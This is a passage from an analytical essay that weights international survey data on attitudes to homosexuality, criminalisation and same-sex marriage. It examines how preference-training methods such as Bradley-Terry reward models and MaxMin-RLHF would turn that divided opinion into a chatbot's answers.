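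The Williams Institute's result is harder to reconcile with the rest. Opinion may have softened since 2013, and "LGBTQ people" may attract more sympathy than "homosexuality", but the sample is the most likely explanation for much of the gap. Metro Weekly, an American LGBTQ magazine, quotes the researchers as saying that they lacked a nationally representative sample and could not tell whether their respondents held more positive views than the Chinese population as a whole. Younger people, better-educated people and those who knew someone LGBTQ were more favourable, and 70% of respondents knew someone LGBTQ. A survey that reached too many people in these groups would overstate how favourable Chinese opinion is.

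In the Williams Institute's survey, *Positive Attitudes Toward LGBTQ People in Mainland China*, 46% agreed that they didn't mind LGBTQ neighbours, and others may have somewhat agreed. In the World Values Survey, only 28% of Chinese respondents left homosexuals off their list of unwanted neighbours. The Williams Institute's survey is good evidence that many Chinese people are accepting, but it isn't strong enough to be the basis for 28% of a world figure. Pew's 61% is old, but it is the best number to use for now, and using it doesn't change the world majority.

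### Everyone else who was not asked

Even with China included, the calculation covers only three fifths of the world's 8.2 billion people. The original 25 countries hold 44%. Based on those 25 alone, the world figure could be as low as 23%, if nobody in the other countries disapproved, or as high as 79%, if everybody did.

A developer can handle the missing countries in a few ways. The simplest is to leave them out, which avoids guesswork but amounts to assuming that they resemble the countries on the list. They probably don't, since Pew's 25 include ten current or former members of the European Union and only one Muslim-majority country in the Middle East, Turkey. Another option is to give each missing country the average of its region. That works badly in sub-Saharan Africa, where Pew's three results range from 49% in South Africa to 96% in Nigeria, and nobody could say which of the three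 countries Ethiopia resembles. Statistical models that predict opinion from income and religion do better on average but can be badly wrong about a single large country.

Older answers to the same question are the best filler available. Pew's earlier survey covered 18 countries that the 2025 one left out, including these large ones:

| Country | Population in 2025 (millions) | Morally unacceptable, 2013 |
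|---|---|---|
| China | 1,416.1 | 61% |
| Pakistan | 255.2 | 85% |
| Russia | 144.0 | 72% |
| Egypt | 118.4 | 95% |
| Philippines | 116.8 | 65% |

Adding all 18 raises coverage to 72% of the world's population and the world figure to 58%. The majority also becomes much harder to overturn, because India's figure would have to fall from 59% to about 27%.

The added answers are twelve years old, so opinion may have changed since. Weighted by population, 68% of people in those 18 countries called homosexuality unacceptable, and that share would need to have dropped 21 points, to 47%, for the combined majority to disappear. Disapproval did not fall that much in any of the 22 countries that Pew surveyed twice. The largest falls, in Mexico and Poland, were 16 points, and disapproval in Nigeria rose by 11.

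The remaining 28% of humanity lives in countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Vietnam and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The world majority would disappear only if fewer than 30% of people there disapproved of homosexuality. Equaldex's figures make that unlikely. In Ethiopia 69% named homosexuals as unwanted neighbours, as did 76% in Vietnam and 91% in Myanmar. The neighbours question is a rough measure, but it is unlikely to be wrong by that much.

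Arno Tausch, an Austrian political scientist, reached a similar total with a different method. He estimates that 54.9% of the world's people would reject a homosexual neighbour. His estimate uses the share of people who objected to such neighbours in the 2010–2014 and 2017–2022 waves of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and it covers about 90% of the global population. Coverage that wide must include both India and China, since each has at least 17% of the world's people.

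Equaldex gives a plain average of 41% for the 88 places in the latest wave of Tausch's data. Weighting by population adds about 14 points, compared with 17 in the Pew calculation. Tausch's 54.9% is close to Pew's 52% partly by luck, because objections to homosexual neighbours are well below moral disapproval in several large countries (7% against 28% in Brazil, 74% against 93% in Indonesia) and well above it in South Korea. Tausch's estimate is useful mainly because it covers the places that Pew's 2025 survey missed. It supports the conclusion that most of the world's people live around some hostility towards homosexuality, but it can't confirm that a majority calls it immoral.

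### Whose opinions to count

All the figures so far weight countries by their total population, including children, but Pew interviewed only adults. This counts children as if they held the same views as the adults in their country, which gives extra influence to adults in countries with many children. In Nigeria 41% of people are under 15, compared with 11% in Japan.

Counting only people aged 15 and over, the youngest cutoff in the UN's summary tables, lowers the world figure for Pew's 25 countries from 51.7% to almost exactly 50%. Starting at 18 would probably put it just under half, because the most disapproving countries have more teenagers.

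Weighting countries by adult population is better than weighting them by total population, because the surveys only asked adults. Children also have a stake, since they use chatbots and will live longest with whatever norms the chatbots teach. But younger adults tend to be more accepting than older ones, so assuming that children share their parents' opinions probably exaggerates disapproval. With the 18 countries from the earlier survey filled in, the figure for people aged 15 and over is 57%. This is the most defensible estimate these surveys allow, and it is a clear majority, unlike the figure for the 25 countries alone.

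A developer could also count only internet users, on the grounds that they are the people a chatbot can reach. This would give less weight to countries where many people are offline and, within each country, more weight to the young and the educated, so disapproval would probably be lower. It would also leave out people whom chatbots affect indirectly, such as a villager who has never been online but whose teacher or local official relies on one.

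The narrowest option is to count only a model's users. They have chosen the product and often pay for it, and a company can consult them more easily than it can consult the world. Suppose that people in India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria were half as likely to use a chatbot as people in the other 21 countries. Weighting by users would then put disapproval at 45%, even if users held the same opinions as their compatriots. A company that doesn't offer its product in China would not need to resolve the conflict between the Chinese surveys.

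The drawback is that the makeup of the majority would then depend on the company's marketing. A successful launch in Nigeria would make the model more likely to call homosexuality wrong, and one in Brazil would make it less likely.

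## Turning a divided public into one answer

Suppose a developer accepts the survey data's best estimate that 57% of the world's people call homosexuality morally unacceptable. Someone who asks a chatbot "Is homosexuality wrong?" still expects an answer rather than a percentage. The developer therefore needs an aggregation rule, which combines differing opinions into one answer, and different rules can produce opposite answers from the same opinions.

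### Median, average and largest group

Imagine a public that rates homosexuality on the ten-point justifiability scale, where 1 means never justifiable. In this public, 55% answer 1, 25% answer 5 and 20% answer 10. The majority's answer is 1. So is the median, which is the answer of the person in the middle when everyone lines up from lowest to highest. The mean is much higher:

0.55 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.20 × 10 = 3.8

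A model that followed the median would give the answer that homosexuality is never justifiable. Following the mean would instead produce the answer that it is hard to justify but sometimes justifiable, which is not close to the answer anyone in this public gave.

The two rules also react differently when opinion changes. If six in every hundred people moved from 1 to 5, the median would jump from 1 to 5, but the mean would rise only to 4.0. If instead everyone at 10 moved to 5, the median would stay at 1 and the mean would fall to 2.8. Because the mean depends on how extreme each answer is, it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone whose honest answer is 5 could pull a mean of 3.8 closer to 5 by answering 10. Majority-weighted norms rule out the mean here, since it would override what most people think.

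Many survey questions don't use a scale, so their answers have no median or mean. In Pew's May 2025 survey of Americans, 39% called homosexuality wrong, 37% said it was not a moral issue, and 23% called it acceptable. A chatbot that followed the largest group would call homosexuality wrong, but one that condemned only what most people condemn would not, because the other two groups together made up 60%.

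It is even uncertain which group is largest. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 166 Survey* (2026), which used the same question in March 2025, 39% said homosexuality was wrong, 20% said it was acceptable and 40% said it was not a moral issue. Each survey has a margin of error of about two points, so neither can establish which of the two leading groups is larger. A chatbot that followed the largest group could have changed its answer between March and May even though the share who called homosexuality wrong stayed the same.

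The result also depends on which answers the pollster offers. In Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2025), a telephone poll from the same May, interviewers asked whether "gay or lesbian relations" were morally acceptable or morally wrong, and recorded "not a moral issue" only when people volunteered it, which 1% did. Gallup found a clear majority for "acceptable", 64% to 33%, while Pew found no majority for any answer. Gallup's result was almost the same in May 2026, at 62% to 33%. The different wording and interview method may explain part of the contrast with Pew, but it seems that most people who would choose "not a moral issue" if offered it say "acceptable" when it isn't offered.

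### What preference training does with disagreement

Preference training already contains an aggregation rule, so a developer who uses it may never consciously choose one. Suppose raters compare two draft replies to the question "Is homosexuality wrong?" Draft A says yes and draft B says no, and 55% of raters prefer A while 45% prefer B.

The developer first trains a reward model on these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a score, called its reward, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

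P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts an even split. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. A 55–45 split requires a reward gap of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20. The same gap would result if every rater leaned only slightly towards A, so the rewards don't reflect how strongly people disagree.

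The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number called β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. If training works perfectly, the probability of each answer y is proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its reward:

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

When A and B start out equally likely, the odds of A against B after training are exp(0.20 ÷ β).

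| β | Odds of A against B | Share of replies that give A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

A model reproduces its raters' split only when the penalty weight β is 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, a model whose raters split 80–20 would give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, and a 57–43 split, like the estimate for the world, would become 94–6. With no penalty, the model would give only the answer with the highest reward, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse.

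Exaggerating the majority's view makes sense when the minority has made mistakes, because following the majority then filters out those errors. In a preference dataset that Anthropic released, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labels express a stable preference, while others come from raters who had no real preference.

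Nigerians and Swedes disagree about homosexuality because they hold different values, but the formula treats their disagreement the same way it treats accidental clicks. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research in which disagreement among raters reflected different values, and in which the mix of raters and the handling of their disagreements changed how the trained model behaved.

The percentages in the table depend on four assumptions: there are only two possible answers, a randomly chosen rater makes each comparison, the reward model fits the choices exactly, and training reaches the best possible result. Real reward models don't fit the choices exactly because they score every answer to every question with the same parameters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank an answer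 below another even when every rater prefers the lower-ranked one.

The assumption that both answers start out equally likely matters most. If the starting model gave A only 10% of the time, the trained model would give it 45% of the time at β = 0.1 and 86% at β = 0.05. A majority of raters could therefore prefer "it is wrong" and still get a model that usually says the opposite. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise cautions that the rewards, the starting model and the people all affect whether this kind of training makes answers less varied than people's own.

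The example also assumes the developer trains on each rater's individual choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects instead take a majority vote on each pair of answers and keep only the winner. The 55–45 split then becomes 100–0 in the training data. The reward gap grows as large as the training procedure allows, and the model gives A almost every time, even at β = 1.

### Why a majority can still lose

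With two answers, the one that most raters prefer gets the higher reward. With three or more, an answer can get a lower reward than another even though most raters prefer it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the vote in comparisons with the other answers. The Bradley–Terry rewards fit best when each answer's predicted average share matches its actual share, so an answer with a higher average must get a higher reward.

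We can add a third draft to the example, Draft C, which says there is nothing wrong with homosexuality and that only bigots think otherwise. The 55% rank the drafts A, B, C. The other 45% agree with C but dislike its tone, so they rank the drafts B, C, A.

| Draft | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: it is wrong | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B: nothing wrong with it | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
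| C: nothing wrong, and only bigots disagree | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B now gets the highest reward, although most raters still prefer A to B. Adding C reversed the result even though nobody ranked it first, because B wins every vote against C. An offensive version of A would have helped A in the same way. Language models often write the drafts that raters compare, and they tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that even near-duplicates can change the rewards, so the outcome partly depends on what the model happened to write.

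A Borda count can put the most common answer last. In Pew's American figures for May 2025, more people chose "wrong" than any other answer. But if everyone who chose "acceptable" or "not a moral issue" ranked "wrong" last, it would get only 39% against either of the others and finish last of the three.

The Borda result doesn't apply to every way of collecting preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that preference training does follow pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training also favours A, which wins both of its contests. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method that doesn't use rewards, favours A too. It looks for an answer, or a mixture of answers, that no alternative would beat in a vote, and in its simplest form it would give A every time.

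*Differential Voting* (2026) designs training objectives to match particular voting rules. A developer who wants majority-weighted norms can therefore use a method that follows the majority, but cannot assume ordinary preference training does so.

### When the minority cares more

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If the company trains the chatbot on its users' preferences, it will mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college.

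The same can happen with a moral question. Suppose each of the 55% who prefer A would be one point better off hearing A, and each of the 45% who prefer B would be ten points better off hearing B. Per hundred people, A adds up to 55 points of benefit and B to 450. But the raters' choices split 55–45, so the reward model favours A. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

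Gay people are a minority with more at stake, since the answer is about their own lives. But a conservative religious minority in Sweden might also care far more than the majority around it. A rule that gives extra weight to strong feelings would help both groups, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Even without such a rule, small groups can have too much influence. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a case in which a tiny minority tips preference training towards an answer that is worthless to almost everyone else.

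Raters can manipulate a Borda count too. In the example with three drafts, the 55% could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average from 72.5% to 45%.

Developers could collect better evidence of how much people care. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which, under certain conditions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one was enough to identify the types of raters and the strength of their preferences. The time a rater takes to choose may also provide some of this information.

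### Alternatives to the majority's answer

An estimated 57% of people call homosexuality unacceptable, so an AI following plain majority rule would reply, "Yes, homosexuality is wrong." The other 43% would have no effect on that reply, but several other rules would give them some influence.

A model could report the spread of opinion by replying, "Across 25 countries surveyed in 2025, weighted by population, about 52% called homosexuality morally unacceptable, 20% called it acceptable and 20% said it was not a moral issue. Views differ widely between countries." This reply includes all the main views, but it doesn't answer the moral question, and it goes out of date as opinion changes.

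The developer would still have to decide which questions deserve such a reply, since a survey of opinion is a poor answer to a question about, say, vaccine safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that could help, because it predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both. The model wasn't told which instructions each rater had followed, so the drop came from the conflict between their judgements. A developer could use a similar drop to identify questions that divide people.

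Another option is to sample answers in proportion to opinion. Out of every hundred users who asked, 57 would read "Yes, it is wrong" and 43 would read "No, it isn't." Slocum and colleagues do this by splitting the usual training penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that keeps its answers varied. If the answers start out equally likely and the variety setting is right, the model's replies match the split among raters. But its writing began to get worse at high settings, and the method worked best somewhere between ordinary training and full proportionality. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a different way to make answers proportional to the population's preferences.

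Answering in proportion to public opinion is fair across thousands of conversations, but it is strange for an individual user, who sees a confident reply without learning that another user got the opposite. Someone who asks twice may get both answers. This kind of sampling suits creative writing better, since variety is useful there.

A supermajority rule would let the model make a moral judgement only when, say, two thirds of people share it. The 57% falls short, so the model would reply, "People disagree too much about this for me to call it right or wrong." The same rule would let it condemn extramarital affairs, because well over two thirds of people in the 25 countries that Evans and colleagues surveyed, weighted by population, call them morally unacceptable. But the data don't determine where the threshold should be, and at 55% the model would condemn homosexuality. Someone must also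 choose what the model says when no view reaches the threshold, and refusing to judge is a position that many people on both sides would reject.

A fourth approach protects whichever group the model serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first sort raters into groups. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own group, and repeats until the groups settle. The developer then trains the language model to make the lowest group's average reward as high as possible:

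maximise over π: the minimum over groups u of (average reward of π for group u) − β × (distance of π from the starting model)

At each step, MaxMin-RLHF trains the model to improve its answers for the group that currently has the lowest reward. In tests where GPT-4 played the part of the raters, a single ordinary reward model predicted the minority's choices 70% of the time when the two groups were the same size. When the majority was ten times larger, its accuracy for the minority fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. A language model trained with that reward model beat the original model in 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF raised this to 60%, and also raised the majority's figure from 55% to 58%.

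Both groups could gain because their wishes were compatible. In another of the experiments, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But no answer can satisfy both a group that wants "it is wrong" and a group that wants "it isn't wrong." If each group values its own answer at 1 and the other's at 0, the method can do no better with those two answers than give each one half the time. It would do the same whether the groups split 55–45 or 96–4, because it ignores their size.

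The method works better when there is a third answer that both groups can accept, such as "Many people believe it is wrong, often for religious reasons, and many others see nothing wrong with it. Either way, gay people should be treated with respect." If each group valued this answer at 0.6, the model would give it every time. But a small group that refused every compromise could keep shifting the answer towards its own view. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups and compares their rewards, regardless of the moral arguments for protecting minorities.

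A model could also give different groups different answers, such as "Yes, it is wrong" in Lagos and "No, it isn't" in Stockholm if its norms varied by country. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a training method that does this for groups that may overlap. The method guarantees each group a minimum average benefit, relative to the most that any single policy could give that group. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group would have done 8% better under the best single policy for that group than under the new method. With Nash learning, the gap was 28%.

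People can drink different coffees without contradicting each other, but on moral questions Halpern and colleagues note a concern that personalised answers will reinforce what users already believe. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that dividing the public into groups also only moves the problem. In South Korea, 56% of people call homosexuality unacceptable and 44% don't, so a model for South Korea needs an aggregation rule as much as a model for the world does. Overlapping groups don't fully solve this either. A gay man in Lagos belongs to one group that overwhelmingly condemns homosexuality and another that presumably doesn't. Because the guarantee covers only each group's average, the model could meet it for both groups and still serve him badly.

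## Working out the answer on criminal punishment

Most of the world's people probably think homosexuality is wrong, but the few international surveys on criminal punishment suggest that only around 30% would make it a crime. A model with majority-weighted norms would therefore call homosexuality wrong but would not support punishing it.

### The law in 2026

In May 2026, 65 of the United Nations' 193 member states criminalised consensual same-sex acts, according to ILGA World's *Pride Month*. ILGA World is an international federation of LGBTI organisations that campaigns against these laws and keeps a widely used database of them. Niger's new penal code took effect on 11 June, which should bring the total to 66. *Homosexuality is now illegal in 66 nations* (Stewart, 2026), written for the campaigning website Erasing 76 Crimes, gives the same number. Its map includes Indonesia, where only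 some regions have such laws, so the two lists may not contain the same countries.

Seven states prescribe the death penalty for same-sex acts and the law is uncertain in five more, according to GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time*, which draws on the same database. In 2020 ILGA World named six: Brunei, Iran, Mauritania, Saudi Arabia, Yemen, and Nigeria, where the penalty applies only in twelve northern states. The seventh is presumably Uganda, which introduced the death penalty for some consensual acts in 2023. MambaOnline's *Global LGBTI Equality* lists the uncertain cases as Afghanistan, Pakistan, Qatar, Somalia and the United Arab Emirates. It also mentions reports that Afghanistan and Yemen were actively enforcing capital punishment, so people may face execution even where the law is uncertain.

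Laws have recently changed in both directions. The table combines dates from Stewart, ILGA World's *Pride Month* (2025) and news reports.

| Country | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dominica, Namibia, Niue | Decriminalised same-sex acts | 2024 |
| Mali | Criminalised same-sex acts | December 2024 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Court of Appeal reversed a ruling that had decriminalised them | March 2025 |
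| Saint Lucia | Decriminalised same-sex acts | 2025 |
| Burkina Faso | Criminalised same-sex acts for the first time | 2025 |
| Senegal | Tightened its existing law, with up to 10 years in prison | March 2026 |
| Ghana | Parliament passed a bill that goes beyond its existing ban | May 2026 |
| Niger | Criminalised same-sex acts, with 5 to 10 years in prison | June 2026 |

Before these reversals, the number of countries criminalising homosexuality had fallen from more than 90 at the start of the century to 63, by Stewart's count.

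Ghana's bill was not yet law in early November. It would criminalize identifying as LGBTQ+ or as an ally, with up to three years in prison for identifying as LGBTQ+. De Barros (2026) reports in *Ghana's Anti-LGBTQ+ Bill* that parliament passed it with mistakes, including miscalculated penalties, and must vote on a corrected version before the president can sign it.

### Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act

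Criminal penalties for homosexuality vary widely, and those in Uganda's act of May 2023 are among the harshest. The basic offence carries life imprisonment, and an attempt carries up to ten years. The death penalty applies to "aggravated homosexuality", which covers sex with children but also applies to people with an earlier conviction and anyone whose partner is disabled or at least 75, even if both partners consented. "Promoting" homosexuality carries up to 20 years in prison.

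Ugandan law already allowed a life sentence for sex "against the order of nature". The main additions were the death penalty and offences that involve no sex, such as promoting homosexuality.

In April 2024 Uganda's Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2023 act, including the life sentence and the death penalty. It struck down a few provisions, among them a ban on renting out premises for homosexual acts and a duty to report certain offences to the police. The court had annulled an earlier anti-homosexuality act in 2014, but only because parliament passed it without a quorum.

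The best available evidence of public support for the act predates it. In a survey by ILGA (2016), now ILGA World, 53% of Ugandan respondents agreed that being LGBTI should be a crime, 31% disagreed and 16% chose neither. If that sample was representative, most Ugandans agreed with parliament that homosexuality should be a crime. But the survey did not ask about sentences, so it can't show that Ugandans wanted life imprisonment or executions.

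### Whether people who disapprove also want punishment

ILGA's surveys, run with the Canadian survey company RIWI, appear to be the only large international ones that include a direct question about punishment. For the 2016 edition, 96,331 people in 53 countries completed the full set of questions. The 2017 edition, which seems to be the last, covered 77 countries and territories. Gallup's *World Split on Treatment of Gay and Lesbian People* has newer data from more than 120 countries, but Gallup asked people whether their own area is a good place for gay people to live.

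The 2017 question matches criminalisation better because it concerns relationships, not just "being" LGBTI. The survey asked whether people in same-sex romantic or sexual relationships "should be charged as criminals". *Minorities Report 2017* (Carroll and Robotham, 2017) reports that 29% of 105,606 respondents agreed, 49% disagreed and the rest chose neither. In the 25 surveyed countries that criminalised same-sex acts at the time, 42% agreed and 36% disagreed. Support was highest in Central Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, at 45% in each, so no region had a majority for criminal charges.

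The 2016 edition is more useful for comparing countries because ILGA published a full table of national results. Here they are next to the share of people in each country who called homosexuality morally unacceptable in Pew's survey of 2013 and early 2014.

| Country | Morally unacceptable | Should be a crime | Should not be a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 95% | 44% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 85% | 59% | 23% |
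| Pakistan | 85% | 54% | 28% |
| Russia | 72% | 28% | 55% |
| India | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| Philippines | 65% | 20% | 59% |
| South Africa | 62% | 22% | 61% |
| China | 61% | 20% | 59% |

In all eight countries, most people thought homosexuality was wrong, but only Nigeria and Pakistan had a majority for making it a crime. In the other six, the share who thought it was wrong was at least 36 percentage points higher than the share who wanted it to be a crime. ILGA's commentary says support for criminalization didn't pass 50% in any Asian country, but its own figures for Pakistan contradict this.

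Some of that gap must come from the samples, since Pew set out to represent each country's adults and ILGA did not. But the same gap appears within the 2017 survey. Carroll and Robotham found that almost half of the people who said they could not both respect their religion and accept people attracted to the same sex still opposed criminal charges.

Personal contact may also make people less willing to punish. Among respondents who knew someone attracted to the same sex, 62% opposed criminal charges, compared with 41% of those who didn't. But the causation could run the other way, because gay people are more likely to come out to friends they expect to be tolerant.

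### How far to trust the online samples

RIWI finds respondents among people who mistype a web address or try to open a site that no longer exists. Instead of the page, they see an invitation to an anonymous, unpaid survey. Anonymity is an advantage in countries where an honest answer could be dangerous. But the method reaches only internet users, and only about 3% of the people who saw a question answered it.

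In 2016 and 2017, many people in India, Nigeria and Pakistan were still offline. Internet users there were probably younger and better educated than the general public, so the surveys probably understate support for punishment in poorer countries. Gay and bisexual people may also have been more eager to take part. In the 2017 survey, 21% of women and 16% of men reported some attraction to their own sex, well above what most population surveys find.

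Careless answers push the results the other way in tolerant countries. In Britain, 22% of ILGA's respondents said that being LGBTI should be a crime, twice the share who told Pew in 2019 that society should not accept homosexuality. It seems unlikely that so many British people would accept homosexuality and also prosecute it. Two of the five possible answers expressed agreement, so people who ticked boxes at random would agree 40% of the time, which would raise the figure in Britain and lower it in Nigeria.

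Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In the 2017 survey, 31% of those who could reconcile their religion with accepting same-sex attraction favoured criminal charges, close to the 34% of those who couldn't.

### An estimate for the world

When the 2016 results are weighted by the UN's 2025 population figures, 27% of people favour making homosexuality a crime, 52% oppose it and 21% take neither side. The 53 countries surveyed hold about three quarters of the world's people. Even if everyone elsewhere wanted a criminal law, the world figure would reach only 45%.

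The 2017 edition supports a rougher estimate, because Carroll and Robotham give these results by sub-region. If every country matched the average for its sub-region, 32% of people would favour criminal charges and 45% would oppose them. This estimate covers about 88% of the world's population.

Both estimates assume that the people who answered online represent their countries. Suppose instead that the 2016 survey could not reach half the people in the countries it covered. Then 73% of the people it missed would have to want a criminal law for there to be an overall majority for one in those countries. That is possible in Nigeria or Pakistan, but very unlikely in China or Brazil.

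Pew's data provide a check that doesn't depend on internet users. Almost everyone who wants to punish homosexuality presumably also thinks it is wrong. If 57% of the world's people think it is wrong, at least 88% of that group would have to want punishment to make a majority. No country in the table comes close to that ratio. The highest is in Nigeria, where support for a criminal law equaled 69% of the share who disapproved.

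So we can be fairly confident that no world majority wants homosexuality to be a crime. We are less sure that a majority actively opposes criminalisation, because opposition was 52% in one edition and 45% in the other. The answers are also about ten years old, and opinion may have hardened in some of the African countries that have since passed new laws.

### Three requests to a chatbot

Majority opinion has no bearing on the answer to "Is it legal in this country?", but keeping that answer up to date is difficult. A model that relied on training data from early 2024 would give a gay couple the outdated answer that Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had no law against same-sex acts. The couple could now face at least five years in prison in Niger. In Mali, two men received one-year sentences for "unnatural" acts in October 2026, the first convictions since the country criminalised homosexuality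 (Manoël-Florisse, 2026, *Mali*).

A good answer would use a current source, give the law's date and penalty, and cover conduct other than sex. The Associated Press' *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (2026) reports that Niger's code applies the same penalty to anyone who officiates at, witnesses or organises a same-sex wedding, so a guest may need the warning as much as the couple. For Nigeria, the answer would have to mention the northern states, where the penalty can be death.

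Wrongly saying that gay sex is a crime also does harm. A man in Saint Lucia who reads that it is still illegal there may decide not to report an assault or see a doctor. An evasive reply can also put someone at risk, even if it sounds responsible. A person in Niger who followed advice to ask a local lawyer would be telling a stranger something that could lead to an arrest.

"Should it be legal?" is the question that majority opinion could help answer, because it asks what the law ought to be. A model that followed world public opinion would not recommend criminalisation. Based on the 2016 figures, it could add that most people oppose criminalisation, but the 2017 figures support only the weaker claim that opponents outnumber supporters.

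A model that followed national rather than world opinion would defend criminalisation in four of the 53 countries in ILGA's 2016 survey, where majorities said that being LGBTI should be a crime: Nigeria (59%), Ghana and Pakistan (both 54%), and Uganda (53%). If it followed national law instead, it would defend criminalisation in many more countries, including some where the public seems to disagree. In Trinidad and Tobago, only 20% said it should be a crime and 52% said it should not, yet same-sex acts are illegal there again.

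A developer who had only surveys of moral attitudes might treat disapproval of homosexuality as support for punishing it. The model would then tell an Indian user that most Indians want gay sex to be a crime, when only 31% of ILGA's respondents did. A gay teenager in Delhi who believed that would think the people around him were far more hostile than they are. Refusing to discuss the question would also fail users. A Ghanaian student writing about the new bill needs to know the arguments for and against it, not just that the subject is sensitive.

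A user who writes "Help me report my neighbour" is asking the model to help act against a particular person. The surveys don't cover that. Carroll and Robotham asked how people would respond to a neighbour who had same-sex relationships. The options ranged from supporting the neighbour to trying to change them, and did not include going to the police. In criminalising countries, 29% said they would try to change a male neighbour and 32% a female one. People can support a law without wanting neighbours to inform on each other, so even a clear majority for criminalisation would not show that most people want a chatbot to help someone report a neighbour.

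Most of the harm from helping would fall on the neighbour, who has no say in the conversation and may not be gay. ILGA World reports that Senegal's tougher law set off a wave of arrests and violence. In Bamako, Mali's capital, two men suspected of being gay were murdered on 14 and 18 October 2026, about a week before the convictions. A hostile user loses little if the AI refuses, since he can still contact the police himself.

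Not everyone who asks will be hostile, though. A landlady in Kampala may have heard that she will go to prison unless she reports her gay tenants. In 2024, Uganda's Constitutional Court struck down both the duty to report and the ban on letting premises. If the model refused to answer, she might report them out of fear. Telling her about the ruling, after checking that it still stands, could protect her and her tenants.

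## Working out the answers on marriage and gender identity

A person can oppose jailing gay couples and still not want them to marry, so the world's likely opposition to criminal laws doesn't mean that most people support same-sex marriage. The evidence on marriage is better than that on punishment because it comes from representative samples and includes India. In the half of the world it covers, opinion is split nearly evenly. On gender identity, surveys cover too few people to identify a world majority.

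### Same-sex marriage in 32 places

Pew Research Center's *How people around the world view same-sex marriage* (2023) has the widest recent evidence. It combines interviews with about 49,000 adults in 32 places, conducted between June 2022 and September 2023. Interviewers asked whether people strongly favoured, somewhat favoured, somewhat opposed or strongly opposed "allowing gays and lesbians to marry legally". Support ranged from 2% in Nigeria to 92% in Sweden. Pew's *Key facts about same-sex marriage around the world* (2026) still relies on these results.

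If each of the 32 places counts equally, average support for same-sex marriage is 54%. Weighting them by population gives about 50% in favour and 46% against, with the remaining 4% giving no answer. The population figures are the United Nations estimates that INED's *Projections by countries* lists for the largest countries.

That small lead depends on India, where 53% were in favour and 43% against. Without India, 47% favoured same-sex marriage and 49% opposed it. The lead would also disappear if four in every hundred Indians switched from support to opposition.

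In India, the share of people who oppose same-sex marriage is 16 points lower than the share who call homosexuality morally unacceptable. In most countries, opposition to same-sex marriage is about as common as that moral view, or more common.

| Country | Morally unacceptable, 2025 | Oppose same-sex marriage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 96% | 97% |
| Indonesia | 93% | 92% |
| Kenya | 80% | 90% |
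| India | 59% | 43% |
| South Korea | 56% | 56% |
| South Africa | 49% | 59% |
| United States | 39% | 34% |
| Brazil | 28% | 40% |
| Japan | 21% | 26% |

Unless Indian opinion changed between the two surveys, at least 12% of Indians must think both that homosexuality is immoral and that gay couples should be able to marry. If as many Indians opposed same-sex marriage as call homosexuality immoral, the weighted result would be about 43% in favour and 53% against. Basing a world answer on one country's result would be risky when that result fits the general pattern so poorly.

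Opponents also feel more strongly. Weighted by population, Pew Research Center's full results show 35% strongly opposed and 26% strongly in favour. In Japan, 68% of adults are in favour, but only 11% are strongly in favour.

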